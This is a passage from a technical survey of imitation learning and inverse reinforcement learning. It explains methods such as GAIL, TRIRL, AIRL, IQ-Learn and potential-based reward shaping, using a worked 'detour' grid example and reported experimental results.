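so log D − log(1 − D) is the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The learner earns more for steps it takes too rarely and less for steps it takes too often. Training GAIL in this way reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two occupancies are equal. (The optimal-transport rewards described earlier use a distance between states instead.) Ciosek points out that the total variation distance is at most twice the square root of this divergence. A divergence of 0.01 therefore guarantees only a distance of 0.2 or less, so the match has to be very close before the guarantee means much.

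When the recordings contain only states, a discriminator can compare transitions but not the actions behind them. Equal transition occupancy guarantees equal return only if the reward depends on transitions alone. Suppose a second action in the detour example also led from S to D1 but had a reward of −4 instead of −1, perhaps because it used more energy. A learner that chose it would match the expert's transitions but earn 3.2 instead of 6.2. The disagreement about actions that Yang and colleagues measured can lower return in this way. Comparing single states loses even more information, because two learners that circle a track in opposite directions can visit every state equally often.

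### Trust Region IRL and the trouble with local rewards

A discriminator's reward depends on the learner's current behaviour. Suppose a learner in the detour example takes the expert's route half the time and goes to B the other half. The expert moves from S to D1 twice as often, so the log-ratio reward for that step is ln 2 = 0.69. Once the learner always takes the expert's route, the reward for the same step is ln 1 = 0, although the step is as good as ever. (The log-ratio also mixes reward with value.)

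In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) object that such rewards are only local. The discriminator corrects the policy that produced the latest trajectories, and the policy takes a few update steps before the reward changes again. They blame this for the instability of adversarial training. It also means that the final discriminator may not be able to train a new learner, because it has adapted to a policy that already behaves much like the expert.

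Classical IRL avoids the problem by finding the best policy for each new reward before changing the reward again. This gives steady improvement, but solving a full reinforcement-learning problem every time is impractical for most robots. Diwan and colleagues' method, TRIRL, needs only a small policy change in each round.

1. The current policy collects trajectories, and a discriminator estimates the log-ratio between the expert's occupancy and the learner's.
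2. The reward moves a fraction c of the way towards that estimate, multiplied by a constant.
3. The policy improves under the new reward, but only within a trust region, which limits how far its action probabilities can move from the old ones.
4. The program shrinks the change in the reward to c/(1 + λ), where λ measures how strongly the limit held the policy back.

Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy from the third step is optimal for the corrected reward when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. The proof works because limiting the policy change has the same effect as adding the old policy's log-probabilities to the reward. Those log-probabilities can stand in for the old reward, because the old policy was optimal for it. The new policy is therefore optimal for a blend of the old and new rewards, which amounts to a smaller step in the same direction. If c is 0.2 and λ is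 3, for example, the reward moves by only 0.05.

The tests covered five simulated walking and running tasks and several harder tasks with simulated Unitree robots. Across 20 runs per task, TRIRL's aggregate score was 2.4 times that of the best earlier methods. Two of the tasks used motion-capture recordings of walking and running that didn't include actions, so TRIRL can also work with states alone.

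A separate test checked whether the learned reward could train a new learner from scratch. The table compares normalised scores for TRIRL and AIRL, an adversarial method designed to recover reusable rewards.

| Task | Method | Original training | New learner | New learner, changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Point maze | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
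| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-cheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 in wind, 0.30 in Mars gravity |
| Half-cheetah | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 in wind, −0.10 in Mars gravity |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | not tested |

AIRL's scores fell sharply on three of the four tasks when a new learner used its reward, which supports the objection to local rewards. But AIRL did better than TRIRL on the hopper in the original training, so the paper's claim that TRIRL trained best doesn't hold on that task. The comparison is also noisy, because only a fraction of the runs with AIRL and a third method, NEAR, reached any meaningful performance.

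Giving GAIL the same trust-region technique didn't produce similar results, and neither did averaging several discriminators without correcting the reward. This makes it more likely that the correction itself matters. But the theorem doesn't hold exactly for neural networks, and rewards that agree in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another, as the low score in Mars gravity illustrates.

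Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) also avoid adversarial training in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Their theoretical framework guarantees that the likelihood of the expert's behaviour rises with each update. The practical algorithm based on it matched or beat earlier methods on simulated robots and on a task modelling real animal behaviour.

### A fixed reward for doing what the expert did

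A changing reward may not be necessary. Ciosek analyses a much simpler, fixed reward, which gives the learner 1 for any state-action pair in the expert's recordings and 0 for any other. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise it.

In the detour example, this solves the loitering problem. The expert's route earns 1 at every step and still returns 2.71. Waiting earns nothing because the expert never waited, and going to B also earns nothing. Greedy and farsighted learners both follow the expert to G, so a matching reward can still lead to the goal when summed over steps if near misses earn no credit.

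Ciosek proves that this works in general when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. If the learner earns an average of 1 − κ per step, it is following the expert almost all the time. Its average true reward is then at least

(1 − κ) × expert's average − 4τκ

for any true reward between 0 and 1. Here τ is the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the expert's starting point to stop mattering. If the expert averages 0.8 per step, τ is 5 and κ is 0.01, the learner is certain to average at least 0.59.

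The proof assumes that the task never ends and that the learner maximises its average reward per step. These conditions rule out the loops that Kostrikov and colleagues described. In their three-state problem, a learner with γ = 0.99 would still loop under the fixed reward, because the direct route earns 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 and going back once earns 1 + 0 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 2.95. If the task restarted at the goal and continued forever, the expert would earn 1 at every step, and any learner that went back would average less.

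The rule fails for stochastic experts, who choose at random among several actions. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every random one. Suppose an expert goes from D1 to D2 half the time and to X the other half. Both moves earn a reward of 1, so a learner that always goes through X gets the highest possible score. Its true return is 5.3, while the expert averages 5.75. Ciosek concludes that no method using one fixed reward and one run of reinforcement learning can work for stochastic experts in general.

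The theorem also requires an unrealistic amount of data. With six states, a mixing time of 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires at least 3.8 million recorded steps. In practice, the method needed much less data. With 16 recorded episodes, it did about as well as the best alternatives on four simulated walking and running tasks, and it took less than half as long to run as GAIL.

Those experiments used a softer reward, 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest expert state-action pair, because exact matches almost never occur with continuous states and actions. The theorem doesn't cover this reward, which gives credit for near misses, much like the nearest-state rule that never succeeded in Dong and colleagues' online tests. Ciosek's version may have worked because it also compares actions, and because walking repeats the same movements, so matching a state from the wrong part of the recording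 does little harm.

### Cloning without a penalty for length

The result most favourable to step-by-step imitation needs neither a reward nor access to the environment. Foster and colleagues study behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual training method, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, they show that with probability 1 − δ the loss in return is at most

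8R × ln(2K/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward, K is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes. H doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and 95 per cent confidence, the loss is at most 8.5 per cent of R whether an episode has ten steps or 10,000.

The proof treats each episode as a whole. A learner can lose at most R times the probability that it departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. Both follow the same path until the first departure, so this probability can be measured in the expert's recordings, even though the learner will later act on its own. For example, a candidate that departs from the expert in one episode out of ten has a 99.5 per cent chance of conflicting with at least one of 50 recordings, however long they are.

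This is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds the error per step fixed as the episode gets longer. Foster and colleagues' result fixes the number of recordings instead. Longer recordings contain more steps, so the error per step can fall as H rises. If the reward can be as much as 1 at every step, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, but the loss doesn't grow with H if the task gives a reward only once, at the end.

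The guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. If the best candidate still errs at a rate ε per step, the loss can again be as large as RHε. The learner must also use the same rule throughout the episode, or at least share parameters between steps, as neural networks usually do. With a separate rule for each step, ln K grows with H and the bound becomes quadratic again. For stochastic experts the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and a reward at every step can make the number of recordings needed grow with H².

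Foster and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions for deterministic experts, a learner that can question the expert has no general advantage over one that has only recordings. They also construct exceptions, including one where the expert's first action follows a rule too complicated to learn but the correction at the second step is simple. A learner that can ask for the correction then needs only a few episodes, while one that has only recordings needs a great many.

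In their experiments, the loss didn't grow with episode length for a simulated walker or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow when the learner had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, a task in which longer sequences require a more complex expert.

### When the learner can never match an action exactly

A robot's actions are usually continuous quantities, such as forces or angles. If the expert turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.01, the learner has departed from the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value from n examples of a smooth function, yet still have zero chance of matching it exactly. The learner then departs from the expert somewhere in the episode with probability 1, so Foster and colleagues' bound no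 longer limits the loss.

One might hope that small errors would stay small in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially. But Simchowitz and colleagues construct stable systems in which the loss is at least on the order of 1.05^H times the error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The expert in these systems is smooth and deterministic, and so is the learner. (Adding the same amount of random noise in every state doesn't help.)

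The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart using the recordings. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recordings makes small errors grow in at least one of the systems.

The result applies to anything learned from the recordings alone, including IRL without further trials and even methods given the true reward. The recordings don't show how the system responds to the learner's actions. With that information, the learner could use only policies that keep the system stable, and small errors would remain small.

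Plain cloning also works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. More complex policies can avoid the problem too, including diffusion policies and those that commit to several actions at a time. In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary cloning, and committing to four or eight actions improved it further, but every learned policy eventually did worse than doing nothing. When the system is unstable, the error of any method that learns only from recordings grows exponentially in the worst case.

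This is a worst case over specially built systems. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, yet its loss didn't grow with the length of the episode. Their theorem fits tasks where a learner can reproduce a choice exactly, such as text generation or board games. For a robot, the outcome depends on whether small errors die out under the learner's own policy, which can't be determined from the error on the recordings.

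A learner with a next-state reward practises in the environment and receives less reward when its errors grow, so the exponential lower bound doesn't apply to it. Ciosek's guarantee doesn't apply either, because the usual distance-based rewards give partial reward for near misses and contain no information about the expert's actions.

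## Learning a value function from the same demonstrations

The guarantees for matching an expert hold even if the learner doesn't know what the expert wanted. That knowledge would help a learner that has strayed from the recordings or found a path blocked, because it has to judge states where it has no expert move to copy. A value function would provide that knowledge. In the detour example, V*(D1) = 8 already includes the toll at D2 and the prize at G. Several methods try to recover such values from the expert's steps alone.

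### What choice frequencies reveal

An expert who never makes mistakes shows only how it ranks the options, not how much better one is than another. The step from S to D1 shows that the expert prefers the detour to B, but the margin could be 5.2 or 0.01. Measuring the margin requires an expert who sometimes errs, and who errs less often when a mistake loses more value. The usual assumption is that each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of choosing an option by e, or about 2.72.

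Suppose a state has two successors, left and right, and a baseline policy with no goal moves to each half the time. The expert goes left 80 per cent of the time. The expert's odds are 4 to 1 and the baseline's are 1 to 1, so

V(left) − V(right) = ln 4 = 1.39

The learned values depend on the baseline as much as on the expert. If the baseline went left 90 per cent of the time and the expert went each way equally often, the right-hand state would be worth ln 9 = 2.20 more than the left-hand one, because the expert would have cut the odds of going left from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 1.

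In the detour example, going to D1 is worth 5.2 more than going to B. An expert who followed this rule would choose D1 about 181 times for every visit to B, so 20 recordings would probably contain no visit to B. The best-fitting difference in value would then be infinite. With 90 visits to D1 and 10 to B, the best-fitting difference would be 2.2. But the same split could come from a careless expert with γ = 0.9, for whom the true difference is 5.2, or a more careful one with γ = 0.6, for whom the true difference is 1. This is because frequencies measure value on a scale that depends on how careful the expert is.

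Economists have long used this relation to study people's decisions. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) describes methods that first estimate how often people make each choice in each situation, then convert those frequencies into value differences. The frequency estimates are unreliable when there are many possible situations, because few observations fall into each, and their errors carry over to the values.

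### Fitting values without planning

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) derive the relation for a special class of problems in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. In these problems, the decision maker chooses the probabilities of the next states directly instead of choosing among actions. It incurs a penalty for departing from the passive dynamics p, which describe what the system does when nobody controls it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen probabilities and p.

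Their formulas use costs, so the signs here are reversed to give rewards. In state x, the decision maker picks probabilities π(y) for the next state y to maximise

Σ π(y) V(y) − Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/p(y)]

The first term is the expected value of the next state and the second is the price of control. Let M(x) be the average of exp(V(y)) under the passive dynamics. The expression can then be rewritten as

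ln M(x) − Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)], where π*(y) = p(y) exp(V(y)) / M(x)

The sum is now the divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and equals 0 only when the two are the same, so π* is the best choice. Rearranging gives

π*(y) / p(y) = exp(V(y)) / M(x)

The ratio of expert to baseline probability therefore depends on the value of the next state and on a number M(x) that is the same for every successor. Comparing two successors cancels M(x) and leaves the rule used above. The value of the current state is V(x) = r(x) + ln M(x), where r(x) is the reward for being in x. (This equation is linear in exp(V), which gives the class its name.)

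Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, OptV, adjusts the value function V until the recorded transitions are as probable as possible. Classical IRL has to solve the whole planning problem again for every reward it tries, but OptV only computes one step ahead because V already includes all later rewards. The fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Once V is known, the reward follows from r(x) = V(x) − ln M(x).

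OptV needs only state transitions from the expert, but it also requires the passive dynamics. Given those dynamics, the fit depends only on how often the expert entered and left each state. Adding the same number to every value leaves all the ratios unchanged, so OptV determines the values only up to an additive constant.

Dvijotham and Todorov anticipate the objection that this isn't the problem most people want to solve. They answer that physical systems have passive dynamics, such as a pendulum swinging under gravity, and that one can convert an ordinary MDP into this form. The conversion is approximate and has no guarantee of quality.

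OptV was tested on grid worlds with obstacles, which are ordinary MDPs, and inferred values very similar to the true ones. Its policy's cost was 6 per cent above the optimum on a grid of size 9 and 0.3 per cent above it on a grid of size 40. But each method received the exact frequencies of the optimal policy's visits, as if it had unlimited demonstrations. The discount factor was 0.5, so a cost ten steps away was weighted by about a thousandth, which makes this a weak test of long-term goals.

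In a harder test, OptV had only 12,000 transitions from a pendulum that had to keep moving at a constant speed. It estimated the values poorly when it fitted a separate value for every state, but quite accurately when it fitted a smooth function made of ten adjustable bumps. An expert's recordings can therefore be enough to estimate the values of states the expert rarely visits, but only if nearby states have similar values.

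### A classifier with a value function inside

The passive dynamics are usually unknown. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, replaces them with a sample of baseline transitions and trains a classifier to tell these from the expert's. With discounting, the same algebra gives

ln[expert probability of y / baseline probability of y] = r(x) + γV(y) − V(x)

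The classifier has this formula built in. One network computes r for the current state, another computes V for both the current state and the next, and a third corrects for any difference in how often the two datasets visit the current state. Once the classifier has learned to separate the datasets, the reward and value networks can be used on their own. The formula's last two terms, γV(y) − V(x), form a potential difference with V as Φ.

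Uchibe's method uses only states and needs no model of the environment. It can't estimate the expert's carelessness separately, so the scale of the reward and value remains unknown.

For six Atari games, three people supplied the expert data, 1.5 million frames of play. For the baseline, Uchibe took states from these frames, tried a random action in each, and recorded the state that followed. This is easy in a game emulator but often impossible with a real robot. In all six games, a reinforcement learner that received the game's own reward did best when it started from the inferred values. Learners given only the inferred reward ended up playing worse than those given the original reward, which Uchibe attributes to the players' mistakes.

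The board game Reversi is a better test of foresight, because the original reward comes only at the end of the game. The expert data were the winners' moves in games between three simple programs. A learner using both the inferred reward and the inferred values improved fastest and won most often, ahead of learners that received the true result of each game. The winners' moves evidently contained information about distant outcomes that the classifier could turn into earlier feedback.

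Uchibe says the method's main limitation is that it depends on the baseline. If 90 per cent of experts go from S to D1 and the rest go to B, the log-ratios for the two moves differ by ln 9 = 2.2 under an even baseline. With a baseline that goes to B nine times in ten, the same expert data give a difference of ln 81 = 4.4. Uchibe and Doya later combined the log-ratio step with ordinary reinforcement learning in a single method, ERIL (*Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, 2020).

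### The same choices fit many values

These methods determine a value function because they assume that the unknown part of the reward depends only on the current state. Without that assumption, the expert's choices say nothing definite about value. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier theorem to this effect. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, any discount factor, and any function v of states whatsoever. Exactly one reward function then makes the policy optimal with v as its value function, provided that the objective includes a bonus for randomness. With the weight of the bonus set to 1, the reward is

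r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

In the detour example, if a careful expert's rare mistakes follow the usual rule, its log-probabilities are roughly proportional to the advantages. The table shows the formula's results for these advantages with two choices of v.

| Move | Advantage | Reward if v = V* | Reward if v = 0 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to D1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
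| S to B | −5.2 | +1 | −5.2 |
| S, wait | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| D1 to D2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D1 to X | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| D2 to G | 0 | +10 | 0 |

Under the first reward function, the expert accepts two penalties to reach a later reward. Under the second, those penalties and the later reward don't exist, and the expert avoids B because B itself is penalized. Both functions explain every choice equally well, including how often the expert makes each mistake, so we can't tell from recordings of one expert in one environment whether that expert was looking ahead.

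A second expert can help. If a person with γ = 0.3 faces the same rewards and goes from S to B, that rules out the second reward function, which makes B the worst move for everybody. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two experts determine the reward up to a constant. It uses the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors, so the observer has to know both discount factors. The test always fails, however many experts there are, if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather.

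### Separating reward from value in adversarial imitation

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the same split into a discriminator. Their method, AIRL, follows the usual adversarial scheme for matching occupancies, but computes the probability that a step came from the expert as

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)], with f = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

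Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to action a in state s. The function g is meant to become the reward, and h the value. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best discriminator gives D = 1/2 everywhere, so exp(f) must equal the expert's action probability. Therefore f is the logarithm of that probability, which is the advantage.

If g can depend on the action, it can absorb the whole advantage and leave nothing for h to learn, as in the last column of the table above. This is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the controls in the detour example, so that the command that used to lead from S to D1 now leads to B. A reward attached to commands still gives 0 for that command and −5.2 for the other, so the learner walks into B. With a reward attached to states, the learner would take the detour.

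Fu and colleagues prove that if g depends only on the current state, then g equals the true reward and h equals V*, each up to a constant. The proof requires deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the current state. It also requires that every state connect to every other through a chain of pairs, where two states form a pair if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

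The detour example shows how hard these conditions are to meet. With the waiting moves included, the chain connects all six states, but the reward depends on the move, because entering D1 gives a reward of −1 and staying there gives 0. Without the waiting moves, a reward for each state would be enough, but the chain no longer connects all the states. D1 pairs only with B, D2 pairs only with X, and G pairs with nothing. A fit could then assign the prize to D1 instead of G without changing any of the expert's choices.

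Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned reward still worked after the environment or the agent's body changed. In one task, a wall in a maze moved to the other side. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" lost the use of two legs. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward from states only | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL, reward from states and actions | −31.2 | −41 |
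| GAIL, policy reused unchanged | −29.9 | −59 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 316 |

Restricting the reward to states turned failure into success in both tasks, though the ant still earned less than half of what it earned with the true reward. When the environment stayed the same, the restriction lowered the score on a running task with a simulated half-cheetah from 1,840 to 892. Diwan and colleagues' later tests were less favourable to AIRL's rewards.

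AIRL needs the expert's actions even when g depends only on the state, because the discriminator has to compute π(a | s) for the expert's steps. AIRL doesn't need a model of the environment, but the learner must be able to practise in the environment itself.

### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid the instability of adversarial training by learning only the action values, Q. A policy follows from Q, because each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q). So does a value for each state, V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), a smooth version of the maximum. The reward is whatever remains after subtracting the future:

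r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

In the detour example, using V* instead of the smooth version, the step from S to D1 gives 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1, which is the correct toll. The step to B gives 1 − 0 = 1.

Training raises the rewards that Q implies for the expert's steps and lowers the value of the starting state. These goals conflict, because the starting value is the reward the best policy could collect from there. The expert's steps therefore have to score well relative to the alternatives. A penalty on the rewards, called a regulariser, makes the solution unique.

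Garg and colleagues prove that, for a given penalty, there is a single best Q and hence a single reward. That reward may still not be the expert's true one. For example, one version penalises the square of the reward along the expert's path. The true rewards there are −1, −1 and 10, whose squares add up to 102. The alternative from the table gives a reward of 0 for each of the expert's steps, so its penalty is 0. Since both fit the expert's choices equally well, the penalty decides between them and selects the alternative, which has no prize.

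IQ-Learn imitated the expert very well. With a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. But Hopper earns reward continually as it moves, so this result doesn't show that IQ-Learn could find a reward three steps away.

Zeng and colleagues object that the implied reward is a poor estimate, because an approximate Q isn't guaranteed to satisfy Bellman's equation. By definition, the equation holds when Q and V are exact, but small errors in them can produce large errors in the reward. If the fitted V(D1) were 8.4 instead of 8, a 5 per cent error, the toll would be 6.2 − 7.56 = −1.36, a 36 per cent error. The action values might still lead to the right choice. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation, that the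 rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't transfer easily.

The standard method requires the expert's actions, and it can learn from the expert's recordings alone or combine them with practice. A variant can work from the expert's states alone, because it replaces the expert's actions in those states with the learner's own. However, it requires information about where the learner's actions lead.

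### The value of staying with the expert

*IQ-Learn* and AIRL aim to learn the expert's own values. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) introduces DILO, which learns a utility V(s, s′) for each transition. This looks similar to the expert's value, but it measures how much moving from s to s′ helps the learner match the expert's occupancy from then on. DILO needs only states from the expert, along with recordings of the learner's own past behaviour, which must include actions but can be of any quality.

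Earlier methods for this setting first trained a one-step model, either a discriminator or a model that infers the missing actions. Errors in that model then accumulated when the learner planned with it or acted on it. DILO skips this stage by rewriting the problem of matching transitions so that the only unknown is V. The training formula requires three consecutive states but no actions. The policy then learns by imitating the learner's own past actions, each with a weight that grows exponentially with the utility of the transition it produced.

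DILO's utility accounts for many future steps, so it can be high for a move that returns the learner to the expert's path later. In the detour example, D1 would have a high utility at S because the rest of the expert's route lies beyond it. But the utility measures only future resemblance to the expert, so, like a matching reward, it would be the same if G gave no reward. Sikchi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in simulation, when learning from images, and on a real robot. They also found that the earlier methods were more sensitive to the quality of the learner's own data. These experiments don't test whether the utilities agree with the expert's values.

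The policy can choose only actions like those in the learner's recordings. If the learner had never gone from S to D1, a high utility for that transition would not reinforce any action.

### Time remaining as a value

A much simpler approach assumes a goal instead of inferring one. If every demonstration ends in success, each recorded state can be labelled with the number of steps left until the end, and a network can learn to predict that number. The negative of the prediction serves as the state's value. This requires only the states in their original order, with no baseline, actions or model of the environment.

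In the detour example, if we assume a reward of −1 for every step, the expert's recording gives S a value of −3, D1 −2, D2 −1 and G 0. The values rise at every step, even where the true reward is negative, so a learner that compares D1 with S would move to D1. These are the values of the expert's policy, and they are the best achievable under the assumed reward only if the expert took the shortest route.

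That assumption of efficiency can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a pause. Suppose the expert stays at D2 for six time steps before entering G. The labels for D2 then run from 6 down to 1, and the network learns their average, 3.5. D1 gets 7 and S gets 8. The pause makes the whole route look longer, though the task hasn't changed. If another expert went through X without pausing, X would have a label of 1 and look much better than D2, even though X has the larger toll.

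Time to the end also doesn't account for other penalties, such as tolls. Without the pause, D2 and X are both one step from the end and have the same value, so the learner has no reason to avoid the larger toll. A recording of a person with γ = 0.3 would end at B after one step, and the network would learn that B is the goal. When every recording reaches G, the network has no data about B and has to extrapolate.

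The method can also lead to the mistake made by the robot that swept the ball away. A network that gives too little weight to the ball would predict that the task is almost finished when an empty gripper is above the basket.

### Rewards from a language model's scores

The formula used by IQ-Learn also applies to language models. At each point in a text, a language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It converts the scores to probabilities in the same way that IQ-Learn converts Q to a policy. If the text so far is the state and the next token is the action, one can read the scores as action values. The reward for a token, without discounting, is then

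reward = score of the token − ln Σ exp(scores at the next position)

*Generalist Reward Models* (2025) argues that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning from the training text. The paper proves that a model trained by reinforcement learning on this reward has a better error bound than the original model. In its experiments, the reward outperformed methods that ask a language model to judge answers, and could also outperform explicitly trained reward models.

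The ambiguity in Rolland and colleagues' theorem applies here too. Suppose a token has a score of 3, and the only two tokens that can follow it have scores of 2 and 0. The logarithm of the sum of those two scores' exponentials is 2.13, so the first token's reward is 3 minus 2.13, or 0.87. Adding 5 to both later scores leaves their tokens' probabilities unchanged but lowers the first token's reward to −4.13. Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine which reward is right. Whatever sets the overall level of the scores, such as the network's design or initial weights, also affects each token's reward.

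The ambiguity mostly disappears when the rewards are added up over a complete text. Each position's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total is

total reward = ln(probability of the whole text) + a constant for the prompt

provided that the value at the end is 0. For two answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher total is simply the one the model finds more probable. A learner that maximises this total will produce the most probable answer. If its objective also includes the bonus for randomness that the theory assumes, the best policy is the original model.

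The reward can still be useful, since a model's most probable answer may be better than a typical one. But it can account for later benefits only through the probabilities, which reflect the choices of everyone who wrote the training text. A writer who accepts a clumsy sentence now to make the argument clearer later will affect those probabilities only if enough similar writers do the same.

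## Acting on a learned value: greedily, as a reward, or as a difference

Once a learner has a value function, it can act greedily by choosing the move with the highest sum of reward and discounted next-state value. It can also use the value of each state it enters as a reward, or use only the change in value from one state to the next as the reward. These three uses lead to different behaviour even when the values are exact.

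In the detour example, acting greedily works, because one move of lookahead from S gives 6.2 for D1 and 1 for B. Suppose instead that the learner's only reward is V* of the next state. Moving to D1 then gives a reward of 8, moving to D2 or waiting there gives 10, and moving to G gives 0 because G is a final state. Even a greedy learner therefore stays at D2, and so does a farsighted one. The farsighted learner's return is 8 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 98 in collected values, but its true return is −1.9.

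### Rewards that cancel along the way

Reward shaping means adding rewards to speed up learning, and it can easily change what the learner ends up doing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

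Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ (phi) of states, called a potential, and add to each step's reward the potential difference

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Their theorem states that this never changes which policies are optimal. It also has a converse. If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, potential differences are the only extra rewards that are sure to be safe. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

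The proof adds up the rewards over an episode. For three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the shaped return is

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Both γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

However long the episode is, the sum telescopes to two terms, one for the first state and one for the last. The learner can't change Φ(s₀), because the episode has already started in s₀. If Φ is 0 in every final state, the last-state term disappears, and shaping lowers every route's return by the same amount. In an episode that never ends, that term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

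The condition on final states is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. The learner compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and chooses the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In the detour example, with Φ(G) = 0, a potential above 5.78 at B would lead the learner there, because 1 + 0.9 × 5.78 is about 6.2.

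Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last transition, but this doesn't help, because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too. The potential has to be 0 wherever the episode stops, even when a time limit ends it in an ordinary state, though that state can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

Shaping changes how quickly the learner finds a good policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates whether its initial action values include the potential or it receives the potential differences as rewards. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start. Klassen notes that V* would be an especially good one, because every state's best achievable value would then be 0, leaving little to learn.

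### The difference in the detour example

With V* as the potential, each move's score is r + γV*(next state) − V*(current state). This score equals the move's advantage when the move has only one possible outcome.

| Move | Reward | Potential difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to D1 | −1 | 7.2 − 6.2 = 1 | 0 |
| S to B | +1 | 0 − 6.2 = −6.2 | −5.2 |
| S, wait | 0 | 5.58 − 6.2 = −0.62 | −0.62 |
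| D1 to D2 | −1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 |
| D1 to X | −2 | 9 − 8 = 1 | −1 |
| D1, wait | 0 | 7.2 − 8 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
| D2 or X to G | +10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| D2 or X, wait | 0 | 9 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

At D1 and D2 the rise in value exactly offsets the toll, and at G the fall in value offsets the prize. The expert's moves all score 0 and every other move from an expert state scores less, so greedy and farsighted learners both follow the expert. Waiting never raises the total score, as it can when the matching reward is always positive.

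If an obstacle closes D2 and the learner keeps the old values, a greedy learner walks to D1 and stays there, because waiting scores −0.8 and moving to X scores −1. The old V*(D1) = 8 is based on a route that no longer exists, so it overstates D1's value. A farsighted learner instead adds up the scores along whole routes.

| Behaviour with D2 blocked | Sum of scores | True return |
|---|---|---|
| S, D1, X, G | −0.9 | 5.3 |
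| Go to B | −5.2 | 1 |
| Wait at S for ever | −6.2 | 0 |
| Go to D1 and wait there for ever | −7.2 | −1 |

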